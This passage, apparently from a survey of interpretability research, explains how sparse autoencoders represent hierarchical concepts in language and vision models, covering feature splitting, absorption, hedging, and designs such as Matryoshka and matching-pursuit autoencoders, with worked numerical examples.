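Here $d_p$ and $d_c$ are the decoder vectors of the parent and the child, and $d_c^*$ is the direction in which the network represents the child's concept. All three have length one. The score is high only if $d_p$ and $d_c$ both point partly along $d_c^*$.

In an invented three-dimensional example, the "bird" latent has the decoder vector $(1, 0, 0)$. The "chicken" latent adds only what distinguishes chickens from other birds, $(0, 1, 0)$. The network's direction for chickens contains both parts, say $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$. The score for bird and chicken is the smaller of 0.8 and 0.6, which is 0.6. A politics latent with the vector $(0, 0, 1)$ gets the smaller of 0.8 and 0, which is 0. Comparing the decoder vectors directly would not show that chicken belongs with bird rather than politics, because the chicken latent is at right angles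 to both.

Real dictionaries look much like this. Among pairs with perfect coverage, the cosine similarity between the two decoder vectors averaged 0.044 in absolute value in a Tree SAE and 0.060 in an ordinary one. Two random directions in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions would average about 0.03. The child's encoder vector is no more useful. In a simplified model of training, Cao and colleagues show that it ends up close to $d_c - k\,d_p$, where $k = d_p \cdot d_c$. Its dot product with the parent's decoder vector is then $k - k = 0$, whether or not the parent is genuine.

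The direction $d_c^*$ therefore has to come from outside the dictionary. Cao and colleagues train a linear probe to separate the tokens on which the child fires from all other tokens, and use the probe's weights as $d_c^*$. They count a pair if both of its decoder vectors are among the five in the dictionary that align best with the probe.

The time latent scored well with its two genuine children and much lower with the political one. The test of the dense latent used a probe for each of the ten latents with the highest coverage. The dense latent ranked only in the top 20,000 or so by alignment with these probes, so it contributed almost nothing to the concepts it supposedly covered.

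Cao and colleagues keep the coverage requirement because direction alone does not exclude latents that share part of a direction with the child but are not general enough to be its parent. For example, a latent for number prefixes, which fires on tokens such as "Mon" and "Poly", ranked second in alignment with the probe for "Monday", ahead of the time latent in third. In ordinary SAEs, pairs with higher coverage also passed the direction test more often, so coverage is a reasonable first filter.

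Adding the second requirement still doesn't separate children from combinations. A probe for blue squares should point partly along blue, so "blue square" can still pass the test as a child of blue, as it does with coverage alone. The test also misses a parent that doesn't fire on the child's tokens because of absorption, since its coverage is then low. The probe also learns from the child latent's own activations, so if a "chicken" latent misses half of the chickens in the text, the probe learns to treat those chickens as something else.

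### A right angle between parent and child

In the invented example, "bird" is at right angles to whatever distinguishes chickens from other birds. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) argues that a language model should arrange its concepts this way, and tests the idea without an SAE.

They study the last step of the model, where it chooses the next token. The final layer produces a vector $\ell$ for the text so far, every token $y$ in the vocabulary has a fixed vector $g(y)$, and the probability of $y$ is proportional to $e^{\ell \cdot g(y)}$. If one adds a vector $v$ to $\ell$, the log-odds of one token over another change by

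$$v \cdot \big(g(y_1) - g(y_0)\big)$$

Park and colleagues define a vector for "animal" by the effect of adding it to a model's representation. Adding it must make animal words more likely without changing the relative odds of any two animals or affecting unrelated choices, such as whether the output is in English or French. All animal words, such as "cat" and "dog", must therefore have the same dot product with the vector. All other words share a second value, which becomes zero with a suitable choice of origin. Park and colleagues then scale the vector so that its squared length equals the value for animal words.

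Now take the vector for "mammal" and subtract the one for "animal". The result distinguishes mammals from other animals. Adding the animal vector must not change the balance between them, so the two have to be at right angles:

$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot \big(\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}\big) = 0$$

A similar argument applies to siblings. If the model can assign any mix of probabilities to mammals, birds and fish, their three vectors can't lie on one line, because moving along that line to make fish more likely would also change the odds of birds over mammals. So three siblings form a triangle, and four form a tetrahedron. Such shapes are called *simplices*.

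These angles depend on how one measures them. Park and colleagues first *whiten* the token vectors, which means subtracting their average and rescaling the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. In Gemma 2B, the right angles disappeared without the rescaling.

To test the theory, the researchers took 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. They estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words and checked it on the rest. The theory predicts a score of 1 for members of a category and 0 for other words. Held-out members scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled which vector belonged to which word, the held-out members' scores fell to about 0. The results for Llama 3 8B were similar.

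They also calculated how adding the difference between two parent categories changes the log-odds. The table gives the average and standard deviation of this change over all pairs of words.

| Direction added | Change between the parent categories | Child categories compared | Change between the children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal and reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal and food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
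| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete and player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The averages fit the theory well, but the spread is large. Moving from "plant" towards "animal" favours neither mammals nor reptiles on average. For a particular mammal and a particular reptile, however, it can noticeably favour one over the other, since a change of 1.22 in log-odds multiplies the odds by about 3.4.

### Whether nonsense categories would pass

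*Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* argues that these findings are trivial. It applies Park and colleagues' code to emotion words, to five nonsense categories of about 100 unrelated objects each, and to random rather than learned token vectors. The resulting plots look much like those for animals.

The critique gives two reasons. First, random directions in a space of $n$ dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.022 for Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, so nearly all pairs are close to right angles. Second, whitening pushes the token vectors further apart. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could put all of its token vectors at exact right angles, and any made-up hierarchy would satisfy the theory. This holds only approximately for Gemma, which has about 256,000 tokens.

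This objection to the simplex result is convincing. Three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line, so almost any three categories would pass.

The emotion words are weaker evidence. Under Park and colleagues' definition, every word outside "joy", including sad words, should score zero on the joy vector, and the contrast between joy and sadness lies in the difference between their vectors. The right angle reported in the critique therefore fits the definition, which doesn't require the opposite directions predicted there. One may still object, as in the critique, that this definition is awkward for steering a model, since subtracting joy would not produce sadness.

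Unrelated vectors do not produce a right angle between the parent and the difference "child minus parent", so that angle needs a separate explanation. If a child and its supposed parent have equal lengths and are at right angles to each other, the cosine between the difference and the parent is −0.71, rather than the 0 of a right angle. Park and colleagues confirmed that the cosine was far from 0 when they replaced each parent with a randomly chosen category.

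Overlapping word lists can make the difference between a child category's vector and its parent's vector lie at right angles to the parent's. Park and colleagues give the example of a meaningless child category containing "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and a parent that also contains "France", "scientist" and "diamond". Suppose the six word vectors have length one and are all at right angles, and each category's vector is the average of its words. The parent's squared length is 1/6, and the dot product of child and parent is also 1/6, so the difference is at right angles to the parent. The critique uses a similar made-up hierarchy but adds the word vectors instead of averaging them, and the difference is then not at right angles to the parent.

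When Park and colleagues used complete word lists, shuffled vectors also passed the test, so that version of the result is not evidence about the model. They then drew a separate random 70% of the words for each category, so that the child's list no longer lay inside the parent's. The cosine for shuffled vectors dropped to about −0.2, while the cosine for the real vectors stayed near 0. The drop roughly matches a calculation with averages, which gives −0.24 if word vectors are unrelated and the child has half of the parent's words. The real vectors avoid this drop because words in a category share a component, which a different sample of the category's words still contains.

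Held-out words also help explain the nonsense categories. With 100 words and 2,048 dimensions, some vector will nearly always give every word in a list the same score, whatever the words are. Park and colleagues' animal plots, which the critique recreated for other categories, show the words used in the estimates, so a neat plot is weak evidence. Their February 2025 version does not discuss the critique, but its tests with separate samples and held-out words answer much of it.

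The right angle is real, but it could come from word statistics alone. Nava and Wyart ran the same test, with 70% samples, on Gemma and on artificial vectors built from a single rule, that the similarity of two words falls exponentially with their distance in the taxonomy. In the rule they fitted to a tree of organisms, each step reduces similarity by about 71%. For both Gemma and the artificial vectors, the cosine was close to 0 for true parents and clearly different for shuffled ones. The rule describes fairly well how often words appear together in text. The right angles therefore show that a model's token vectors reflect the taxonomy, but not that the model uses "is a" relations in its computation.

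*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that the test also covers only the vectors at the model's output, and only concepts that fit in one token, so it can't show whether a model places Babe Ruth among baseball players. The same paper looks at such names in the intermediate layers. According to Nava and Wyart's summary, a linear transformation can predict the representation of a general concept from that of a specific one in those layers.

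Park and colleagues conclude that SAE latents for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" would be hard to tell apart because their vectors share a large component. An SAE could instead have one latent for "animal" and others for the differences, "mammal minus animal" and "bird minus animal". These latents would be cleanly separated. The small overlaps between Cao and colleagues' decoder vectors are compatible with this arrangement but don't confirm it, because random vectors overlap almost as little.

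### Comparing latents with the ImageNet taxonomy

Park and colleagues took their list of parent and child concepts from WordNet, so the list did not depend on the model. For image models, ImageNet can serve the same purpose. It is a large collection of labelled photographs whose categories form a tree based on WordNet. If a latent fires on most photographs in every bird category and on few others, it matches the "bird" branch. A latent that fires only on flamingos would be a candidate for its child, and nobody has to judge the pair by eye.

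Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) report in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* that SAE latents from the vision model DINOv2 reveal hierarchical relationships that follow the ImageNet tree. DINOv2 learns from images without category labels, so it can't simply have copied the tree from them. The token that summarises the whole image also carries more information about the hierarchy in later layers.

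Agreement with the tree could still come from visual similarity, since most birds look more like other birds than like furniture. A harder test would use branches whose members look different, such as musical instruments, which include pianos, flutes and drums. Disagreement is also hard to interpret. A model might group gulls with ships because both appear against the sea, and a comparison with ImageNet would count this as an error even if the model relies on that grouping.

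## How an ordinary sparse autoencoder distorts a hierarchy

Tests for parent and child features start from the latents an SAE has already learned, but training rewards only accurate reconstruction and few active latents. When features form a hierarchy, an SAE can often activate fewer latents by leaving out the parent latent or by not firing it on some inputs where the parent feature is present.

### From one base64 latent to many

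Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) named feature splitting in *Towards Monosemanticity*, where they trained SAEs of several sizes on a one-layer language model. The SAE with 512 latents had one latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

The three latents looked like duplicates at first, but one fired mainly on letters within base64 and another mainly on digits. The digit latent predicted that the next token would not be a digit, as expected, because the model's tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token. The third fired on base64 that decodes to ordinary text, a distinction nobody had thought to look for. Similarly, a latent for "the" in mathematical writing, which promoted words like "denominator", was replaced by narrower ones, including one for machine learning that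 promoted "dataset" and one for abstract algebra that promoted "quotient". The links between latents in autoencoders of different sizes did not form a tree, because latents merged as well as split.

This kind of splitting can be harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes an SAE with one latent for tokens starting with a capital L and another for those starting with a lowercase l. Checking whether either latent fires is enough to detect "starts with L".

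The distortion is worse when many specific latents replace a general one. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks. Each new latent is easy to interpret, but the dictionary no longer has a latent for punctuation in general, even though the network may well use punctuation as a single feature. The punctuation direction remains only as a shared component of the new decoder vectors.

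Splitting also can't always separate a child from the rest of its parent. An ordinary SAE latent fires on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that a group of such latents, all firing together, can pick out a concept only if no other input lies in the region enclosed by the concept's examples. If a child's examples sit at −1 and 1 along a line and another example of the parent sits at 0, any group of latents that fires on both of the child's examples also fires at 0.

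### Why the parent stops firing

We can derive absorption from a small example. Let $p$ and $c$ be orthogonal unit vectors, where $p$ is the direction for "bird" and $c$ is the direction for whatever distinguishes chickens from other birds. Birds appear in 20% of inputs and chickens in 5%, so the activations are $p$ in 15% of cases, $p + c$ in 5%, and zero otherwise. An SAE with two latents could represent these activations in either of these ways.

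| | Faithful dictionary | Absorbing dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Bird latent's decoder vector | $p$ | $p$ |
| Chicken latent's decoder vector | $c$ | $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$ |
| Activations for other birds (bird, chicken) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Activations for chickens (bird, chicken) | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |
| Average total activation (L1) | 0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.25 | 0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × 1.41 ≈ 0.22 |
| Average number active (L0) | 0.25 | 0.20 |

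Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, but the absorbing one has the lower sparsity penalty, so training favours it. Its bird latent never fires on chickens and so misses a quarter of all birds. The latent's encoder can achieve this with the vector $p - c$, whose dot product is 1 with other birds and 0 with chickens.

Chanin and colleagues prove a more general version, in which a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the parent's direction the child latent has taken over. Reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$. If $P_{pc}$ is the probability that parent and child are both present, and $P_p$ the probability that the parent is present alone, the sparsity penalty is proportional to

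$$P_{pc}\,(2 - \delta) + P_p$$

In the bird example, this falls steadily from 0.25 to 0.20 as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1. The proof lets the child's decoder vector grow longer as it absorbs more, which SAE training usually forbids. With the length fixed at one, the expression becomes

$$P_{pc}\,\big(1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}\big) + P_p$$

The loss still falls all the way, from 0.25 through 0.23 to 0.22, so gradient descent can move gradually from the faithful dictionary to the absorbing one.

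The proof compares only dictionaries of this one form. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) gives a broader result for an idealised SAE with the same penalty and no restrictions on its encoder. In the best dictionary, no latent is active only when another is. A faithful chicken latent fires only when the bird latent does, so a faithful dictionary of a strict hierarchy is never the best one, whatever data the features come from. Dorrell concludes that splitting is not evidence that a network lacks hierarchies, because the SAE would split them anyway.

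If every bird belonged to one of four equally common species, each with its own latent, all four latents could absorb the bird direction. The bird latent would then never fire, and the SAE could use it for something else. As in the punctuation case, absorption removes a parent latent completely when more specific latents cover all of its inputs.

Chanin and colleagues tested the argument by training SAEs on synthetic data with four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature (the child) occurred only alongside another (the parent), the SAE absorbed the parent's direction into the child latent and left the two unrelated features intact. When the child sometimes appeared alone or the parent's strength varied, the parent latent often fired more weakly than it should have instead of switching off, which they call partial absorption.

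The effect occurs with real features in a story-writing model. In a 300-latent SAE, Bussmann and colleagues found a latent that fired on "she", "girl" and female names, including Lily and Sue. In a 1,000-latent SAE, the corresponding latent no longer fired on Lily or Sue, because each name had its own latent.

### The first-letter experiment

To measure absorption in a language model, researchers need to know which inputs should activate the parent feature. Chanin and colleagues therefore chose the first letter of a word as the parent feature. It is easy to check whether a word starts with S, and a latent for a single word, such as "short", is a natural child of "starts with S".

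They prompted the model Gemma 2 2B with a few words and their first letters, followed by a new word whose first letter it had to supply. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the activations at the new word's token, using 80% of the vocabulary for training and the rest for testing. They then applied SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection for this model. They also trained smaller sets of SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

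They scored latents by F1, which combines *precision* (the share of a latent's firings that are correct) with *recall* (the share of correct inputs on which it fires). The absorbing bird latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.75, for an F1 of 0.86. No Gemma Scope SAE matched the probes on average. First-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, which is the pattern absorption would produce, and low precision and high recall in SAEs with a high L0.

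One latent in layer 3 had an F1 of 0.81 for "starts with S" and fired on most such words, but not on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead. The "short" latent's decoder vector had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly as the main latent normally does, so it added a similar amount of that direction.

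Chanin and colleagues tested whether the model used that component. They measured the gap between the model's score for the right letter and its average score for the other letters. Ablating the "short" latent shrank the gap by more than 6 points, while ablating any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. After they removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. So the model's ability to identify S as the first letter of "short" depended on the part of the latent that pointed along the S direction.

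Their *absorption rate* counts such cases automatically:

1. Find the main latents for a letter. Start with the one that best predicts the letter, and add another each time it raises F1 by more than 0.03. This keeps harmless splits, such as capital and lowercase L, from counting as absorption.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents fires.
3. For each of these words, estimate the effect of ablating every active latent.
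4. Count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect beats the runner-up by at least 1 point and has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.
5. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Larger dictionaries and lower L0 both made it more common. Size may matter because, according to the derivation, a child can absorb its parent only if the dictionary has a latent available for the child. Absorption rates varied widely between letters but showed no clear pattern across layers.

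These rates are probably too low because they leave out words on which the main latents fire weakly and words where several latents share the absorbed direction. The method also stops working after layer 17. By then, attention has copied the letter to the end of the prompt, so ablating anything at the original word has little effect.

### How later benchmarks measure absorption

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of standard tests for SAEs, replaced the ablation step with a calculation that works at every layer and includes partial absorption. Let $u$ be the probe's direction, $a_i$ the activation of latent $i$, and $d_i$ its decoder vector. If the main latents supply less of the probe's direction than the model's activations contain, the score for that word is

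$$\frac{\sum_{i \in \text{absorbing}} a_i\, (d_i \cdot u)}{\sum_{i \in \text{absorbing}} a_i\, (d_i \cdot u) + \sum_{i \in \text{main}} a_i\, (d_i \cdot u)}$$

Otherwise the score is 0. The result for an SAE is the average over all words that the probe classifies correctly.

With $u = p$, full absorption in the bird example gives a score of 1 for chickens and 0 for other birds, or 0.25 on average. If $\delta$ is 0.5, the bird and chicken latents each supply half of the bird direction for chickens, so chickens score 0.5 and the average is 0.125. The original absorption rate would be 0 here because the bird latent still fires.

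The new score may instead overcount absorption. Under SAEBench's default settings, every other active latent that points even slightly along the probe's direction counts as absorbing, so chance alignments add to the total. The score also involves no ablation, so it doesn't show that the model uses what those latents contribute.

In SAEBench's tests, absorption worsened as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, though only slightly for one design with nested dictionaries. A higher L0 reduced absorption. Bussmann and colleagues ran the same benchmark on SAEs for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. At an L0 of 40, an ordinary design had an absorption rate of 0.49 and needed three latents per letter on average.

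First letters are an unusual hierarchy, because the children are mostly single words and the parent concerns spelling, not meaning. They are still the standard test, and Cao and colleagues used them to evaluate Tree SAEs. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of concepts and reports average and full absorption separately.

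Papers use "absorption" in different senses. *HiPACE* (2026) applies it to a dictionary that uses its latents for a shared direction such as "fruit" instead of separate ones for apples, bananas and pears, so the children are missing rather than the parent. When the researchers changed activations along these directions, parent and child directions had comparable effects on the model's output. They attribute the effect to the whole family of directions, not to a single parent latent.

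### What the gaps do to detectors and circuits

The text that most strongly activates the bird latent will all be about birds, so the usual inspection won't show that a detector built on this latent never flags text about chickens. The detector misses the specific cases that have their own latents, and those are hard to guess in advance. Chanin and colleagues raise this concern about latents meant to track bias or deception. They could find the gaps in first-letter latents because they had labels for every word, but nobody has such labels for a feature newly discovered with an SAE.

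Absorption also hides the hierarchy from the usual test, activation coverage. The bird latent's coverage of "chicken" is 0, although "bird" is the true parent of "chicken". The weights may still contain a trace of the relation, since the bird latent's encoder vector contains $-c$ and its decoder vector does not. Chanin and colleagues suggest using this mismatch to detect absorption, but warn that it could have other causes.

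Someone reading a circuit can mistake an absorbed feature for a memorised fact. A graph of how the model spells "short" would show the "short" latent promoting the letter S, with no "starts with S" latent in between. The model would seem to have stored the first letter of "short" separately, when it may be using the same S direction as for every other word that starts with S. Ablating the "starts with S" latent is misleading in a similar way, because it leaves the spelling of "short" unchanged. Transcoders also train with a penalty on active latents, so attribution graphs built with them should be open to the same error.

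Interventions also become less reliable. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter the model gave by switching off the latent for the true letter and switching on the latent for another. In the best cases this worked well on average, but the model's answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. The method worked better on autoencoders with 16,000 latents than on those with 65,000.

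Karvonen and colleagues saw a similar decline when they automated the test in which Marks and colleagues removed gender from a classifier of professions. With most designs, switching off a given number of latents removed less of the unwanted signal when the dictionary was larger. Larger dictionaries require switching off more latents because each one is a smaller share of the whole, but the decline persisted when the researchers varied how many they switched off. They suspect that splitting and absorption cause it.

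### Whether the sparsity level is to blame

Peng and colleagues object that splitting need not happen in every large dictionary. They argue that if a network has atomic features, an SAE with a suitable L0 should recover more of the common ones as it grows, including both parents and children. Parents that disappear from a medium-sized dictionary should therefore return in a much larger one.

The bird example lends some support to this. Suppose training fixes the average number of active latents instead of penalizing total activation. If the limit is 0.20, the absorbing dictionary still reconstructs everything, but the faithful one can't. If the limit is 0.25 or more, both reconstruct everything, so training no longer favors absorption, though it doesn't favor the faithful dictionary either.

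Chanin and colleagues did find absorption in a synthetic test with a fixed limit of 2 active latents per input. But at the frequencies they chose, an average of 2.14 of the 12 features are active at once. A faithful dictionary would have exceeded the limit, while absorption lowers the average number of active latents to 1.90. The result is therefore equally consistent with the objection and with their own account.

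In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested the effect of the L0 limit on synthetic features that tended to occur together or apart. With 50 features and an average of 11 active, an SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all of them. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed in parts of other features. Training favoured the mixed latents because their reconstruction error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true features under the same limit. They prove that when L0 is too low, training moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there. Too small a dictionary has a similar effect, known as hedging. From tests on Gemma 2 2B, they conclude that most SAEs in common use have too low an L0.

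Their synthetic features were correlated but not strictly nested, so these results are evidence about mixing in general more than about lost parents. Raising L0 also has a drawback, since first-letter latents fired on many wrong words at high L0. The best L0 differed between letters, and rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0. Chanin and colleagues concluded from their survey of public SAEs that adjusting size and sparsity would not be enough.

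The outcome depends on how the SAE enforces sparsity. If it penalizes total activation, absorption lowers the loss however weak the penalty is. Dorrell shows that as such an SAE becomes extremely wide, it keeps splitting latents until every distinct direction in the data has its own. Peng and colleagues instead analyze a limit on how many latents can be active at once, and their theory predicts that the parents reappear.

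## Sparse autoencoders designed for hierarchical features

Since 2025, several groups have changed the SAE's training objective or architecture, rather than just the size or L0 of an ordinary SAE. Some of their designs only prevent specific latents from replacing general ones on inputs where both apply. Others also record which latent is the parent of which.

### Dictionaries nested inside one another

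Bussmann and colleagues named the Matryoshka SAE after Russian nesting dolls. It is a single dictionary whose latents have a fixed order. The researchers choose a set $\mathcal{M}$ of increasing sizes, and for each size $m$, the first $m$ latents must reconstruct the input without help from the rest:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aux}}$$

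Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, and the last term revives latents that have stopped firing. The SAE enforces sparsity by keeping only the largest activations across a batch of inputs, so the loss has no sparsity penalty. This fixes the average L0 but lets the L0 of individual inputs vary.

The bird example from the derivation of absorption shows how nesting discourages absorption of a parent latent. The bird direction $p$ occurs alone in 15% of inputs and together with the chicken direction $c$ in another 5%. Suppose the inner dictionary contains only the bird latent, and the outer one contains both. In the absorbing dictionary, the bird latent is off for chickens, so the inner dictionary misses both $p$ and $c$, giving a squared error of 2 on 5% of inputs, or 0.10 on average. In the faithful dictionary, the inner dictionary misses only $c$, for an average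 error of 0.05. Absorption still lowers L0, but it now makes the inner reconstruction worse.

Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with nested dictionaries of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary SAE, and one latent per letter was enough, while the ordinary SAE needed three. The Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance, versus 72% for the ordinary one, and took about 50% longer to train. In their story-writing model, a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents kept a general latent for female words, even though "Lily" and "Sue" also had their own latents.

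Having levels matters more than how many there are. With three levels instead of five, reconstruction improved but absorption increased. With ten, absorption fell slightly, but reconstruction and interpretability got considerably worse. On small models trained only on chess or Othello, where researchers know which features to look for, Matryoshka SAEs did only about as well as the other designs, and slightly worse at high L0.

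The nested loss orders the latents but doesn't link them, so researchers still need a test such as activation coverage to find a latent's children. Martin-Linares and Ling (2025) point out in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that nesting also doesn't guarantee the same useful features across training runs or sparsity levels.

### What a narrow dictionary merges

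The inner dictionary in the bird example can do better than the faithful bird latent. Suppose it mixes some of the chicken direction into its only decoder vector, making it proportional to $p + t\,c$. With the best possible activations, its average error is

$$\frac{0.15\,t^2 + 0.05\,(1-t)^2}{1 + t^2}$$

This is 0.05 for the pure bird latent ($t = 0$) but only 0.035 at $t = 0.30$, because reconstructing every bird slightly wrong produces less error than missing the chicken direction altogether.

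Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) named this effect in *Feature Hedging*. They trained an SAE with one latent on a parent that occurred in 25% of inputs and a child that occurred in a fifth of those. The latent's component along the child was about a quarter of its component along the parent, close to the 0.24 that the formula gives for these frequencies. Raising the sparsity penalty made no difference, because the child never appears without its parent, so mixing it in doesn't make the latent fire more often. When the two features were correlated but not hierarchical, a strong penalty removed the mixing. When they were negatively correlated, the latent took on a negative component of the second feature.

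Absorption comes from the sparsity pressure and worsens as the dictionary grows, while hedging comes from the reconstruction error and worsens as it shrinks. In a Matryoshka SAE, both pressures act on the same parent latent. The table gives the errors for the bird example when the inner and outer dictionaries count equally. The last row uses the value of $t$ that minimizes the total error.

| Dictionary | Inner error | Outer error | Total | Bird latent's activation (other birds, chickens) |
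|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbing | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 | 1, 0 |
| Faithful | 0.050 | 0 | 0.050 | 1, 1 |
| Hedging ($t = 0.16$) | 0.038 | 0.004 | 0.042 | 0.99, 1.15 |

The hedging dictionary's bird latent fires on every bird, so it detects birds much better than the absorbing dictionary's does. But its decoder vector contains part of the chicken direction, so anyone who uses it to strengthen "bird" in a model's activations also strengthens "chicken".

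To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continued training. If the old latents' decoder vectors had included parts of the new features, they should lose those parts once the new latents represent them. They therefore measured how far the old decoder vectors moved along the new ones, and subtracted the movement along random directions. On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was still present at 65,536 latents, but it was far stronger in dictionaries of 4,096 or fewer. The innermost dictionary in Bussmann and colleagues' main experiment falls in that smaller range, with 2,048 latents.

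To remedy this, Chanin and colleagues multiply each level's loss by a weight $\beta_m$. They tested this on a parent feature with three children, using an inner dictionary of one latent. With an inner weight of zero, which gives an ordinary SAE, the parent latent's encoder acquired negative components of the child features, as expected from absorption. When only the inner loss trained the parent latent, its encoder acquired positive components instead. With an inner weight of 0.25, the two effects nearly cancelled.

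In an experiment on Gemma 2 2B, each of five levels had 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, so the innermost level counted about a third as much as the outermost. This design did better than both the ordinary and the equally weighted designs on feature splitting, on probing with a few latents, and on a test of whether ablating one concept's latents leaves other concepts unaffected. It also kept absorption low. Higher weights did better on a test of removing spurious signals such as gender, but the researchers could not explain why.

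Bussmann and colleagues had also tried unequal weights, weighting each level by the number of latents it added. Absorption got worse, and they concluded that equal weights were better. But in their standard set-up, that rule would give the innermost level only a seventeenth of the outermost level's weight. The two results are compatible if the best weighting lies between equal weights and that rule. No single set of weights will suit every parent, since the balance depends on how often each parent appears with its children.

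### Nesting the number of active latents

Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, also call their design a Matryoshka SAE, but they nest something else. Every level can use the whole dictionary, and the levels differ in how many latents may be active:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i \lVert x - \hat{x}_i \rVert_2^2$$

The reconstruction $\hat{x}_i$ uses only the $k_i$ most active latents, and $k_i$ doubles from each level to the next. The few strongest latents are meant to capture coarse concepts, and the later ones are meant to add detail.

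But the strongest latent may not be the most general one. Suppose the first level allows one active latent and the second allows two. The absorbing dictionary can reconstruct a chicken with only its chicken latent, so its error is zero at both levels. The faithful dictionary needs two latents, so it has an average error of 0.05 at the first level. In this example, nesting the sparsity levels favors absorption, while nesting the dictionaries discourages it.

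The design's strength is reconstruction. On CLIP's vectors for ImageNet photographs, the equally weighted version left 0.2% of the variance unexplained, while SAEs trained to keep the 64 or 256 largest activations left 17.2% and 1.1%. The equally weighted version also had 22 dead latents on the training data, compared with about 300 for the other SAEs. But its descriptions were hardly sparse. Its dictionary was eight times as large as CLIP's vector, and the average image activated about 25% of it, or about twice as many latents as the vector has dimensions. Giving more weight to the lowest values of $k$ reduced this ratio to about 1.4.

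### Picking latents one at a time

An ordinary encoder calculates all latent activations at once. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, replaced it with matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing. It starts with the residual $r$ equal to the input and repeats three steps:

1. Find the latent $j$ whose decoder vector $d_j$ has the largest dot product with $r$.
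2. Add that dot product, $d_j \cdot r$, to the latent's activation.
3. Subtract $(d_j \cdot r)\,d_j$ from $r$.

After the third step, the residual is at right angles to the vector just chosen. For example, once the bird latent has accounted for the bird direction in the representation of a chicken, the residual contains whatever distinguishes a chicken from other birds. The procedure therefore suits language models, where Park and colleagues found such right angles.

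Costa and colleagues tested a matching pursuit SAE on 20 synthetic features. Eleven were parents, and three of those had three children each. Ordinary SAEs absorbed the parents into the children. A Matryoshka SAE separated the levels but gave siblings decoder vectors that pointed partly away from each other. Only the matching pursuit SAE recovered the relations both between and within levels, as long as siblings did not overlap too much.

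Hedging would explain the Matryoshka SAE's error. Suppose the parent latent's contribution includes 0.1 of each of its three children's directions. When the first child is present, its latent has to add the missing 0.9 of its own direction and remove 0.1 of each of the other two. The second child's latent has to make the equivalent correction. The decoder vectors of these two latents then have a cosine similarity of about −0.2, even if the children's true directions are orthogonal.

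On four vision models, matching pursuit explained more variance than the other designs at the same L0. Some of its latents in CLIP responded to both images and captions, whereas ordinary SAEs mostly learned separate latents for each. Users can change the number of steps after training, and each extra step can only improve the reconstruction. However, every step compares the residual with the whole dictionary, so encoding with 40 steps takes roughly 40 times as much computation as with an ordinary SAE.

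Results on language models are much less favourable. When Cao and colleagues compared designs on GPT-2 Small, matching pursuit had the best reconstruction, but it did significantly worse than an ordinary SAE on absorption and splitting. Its latents were also harder to interpret and more similar to one another.

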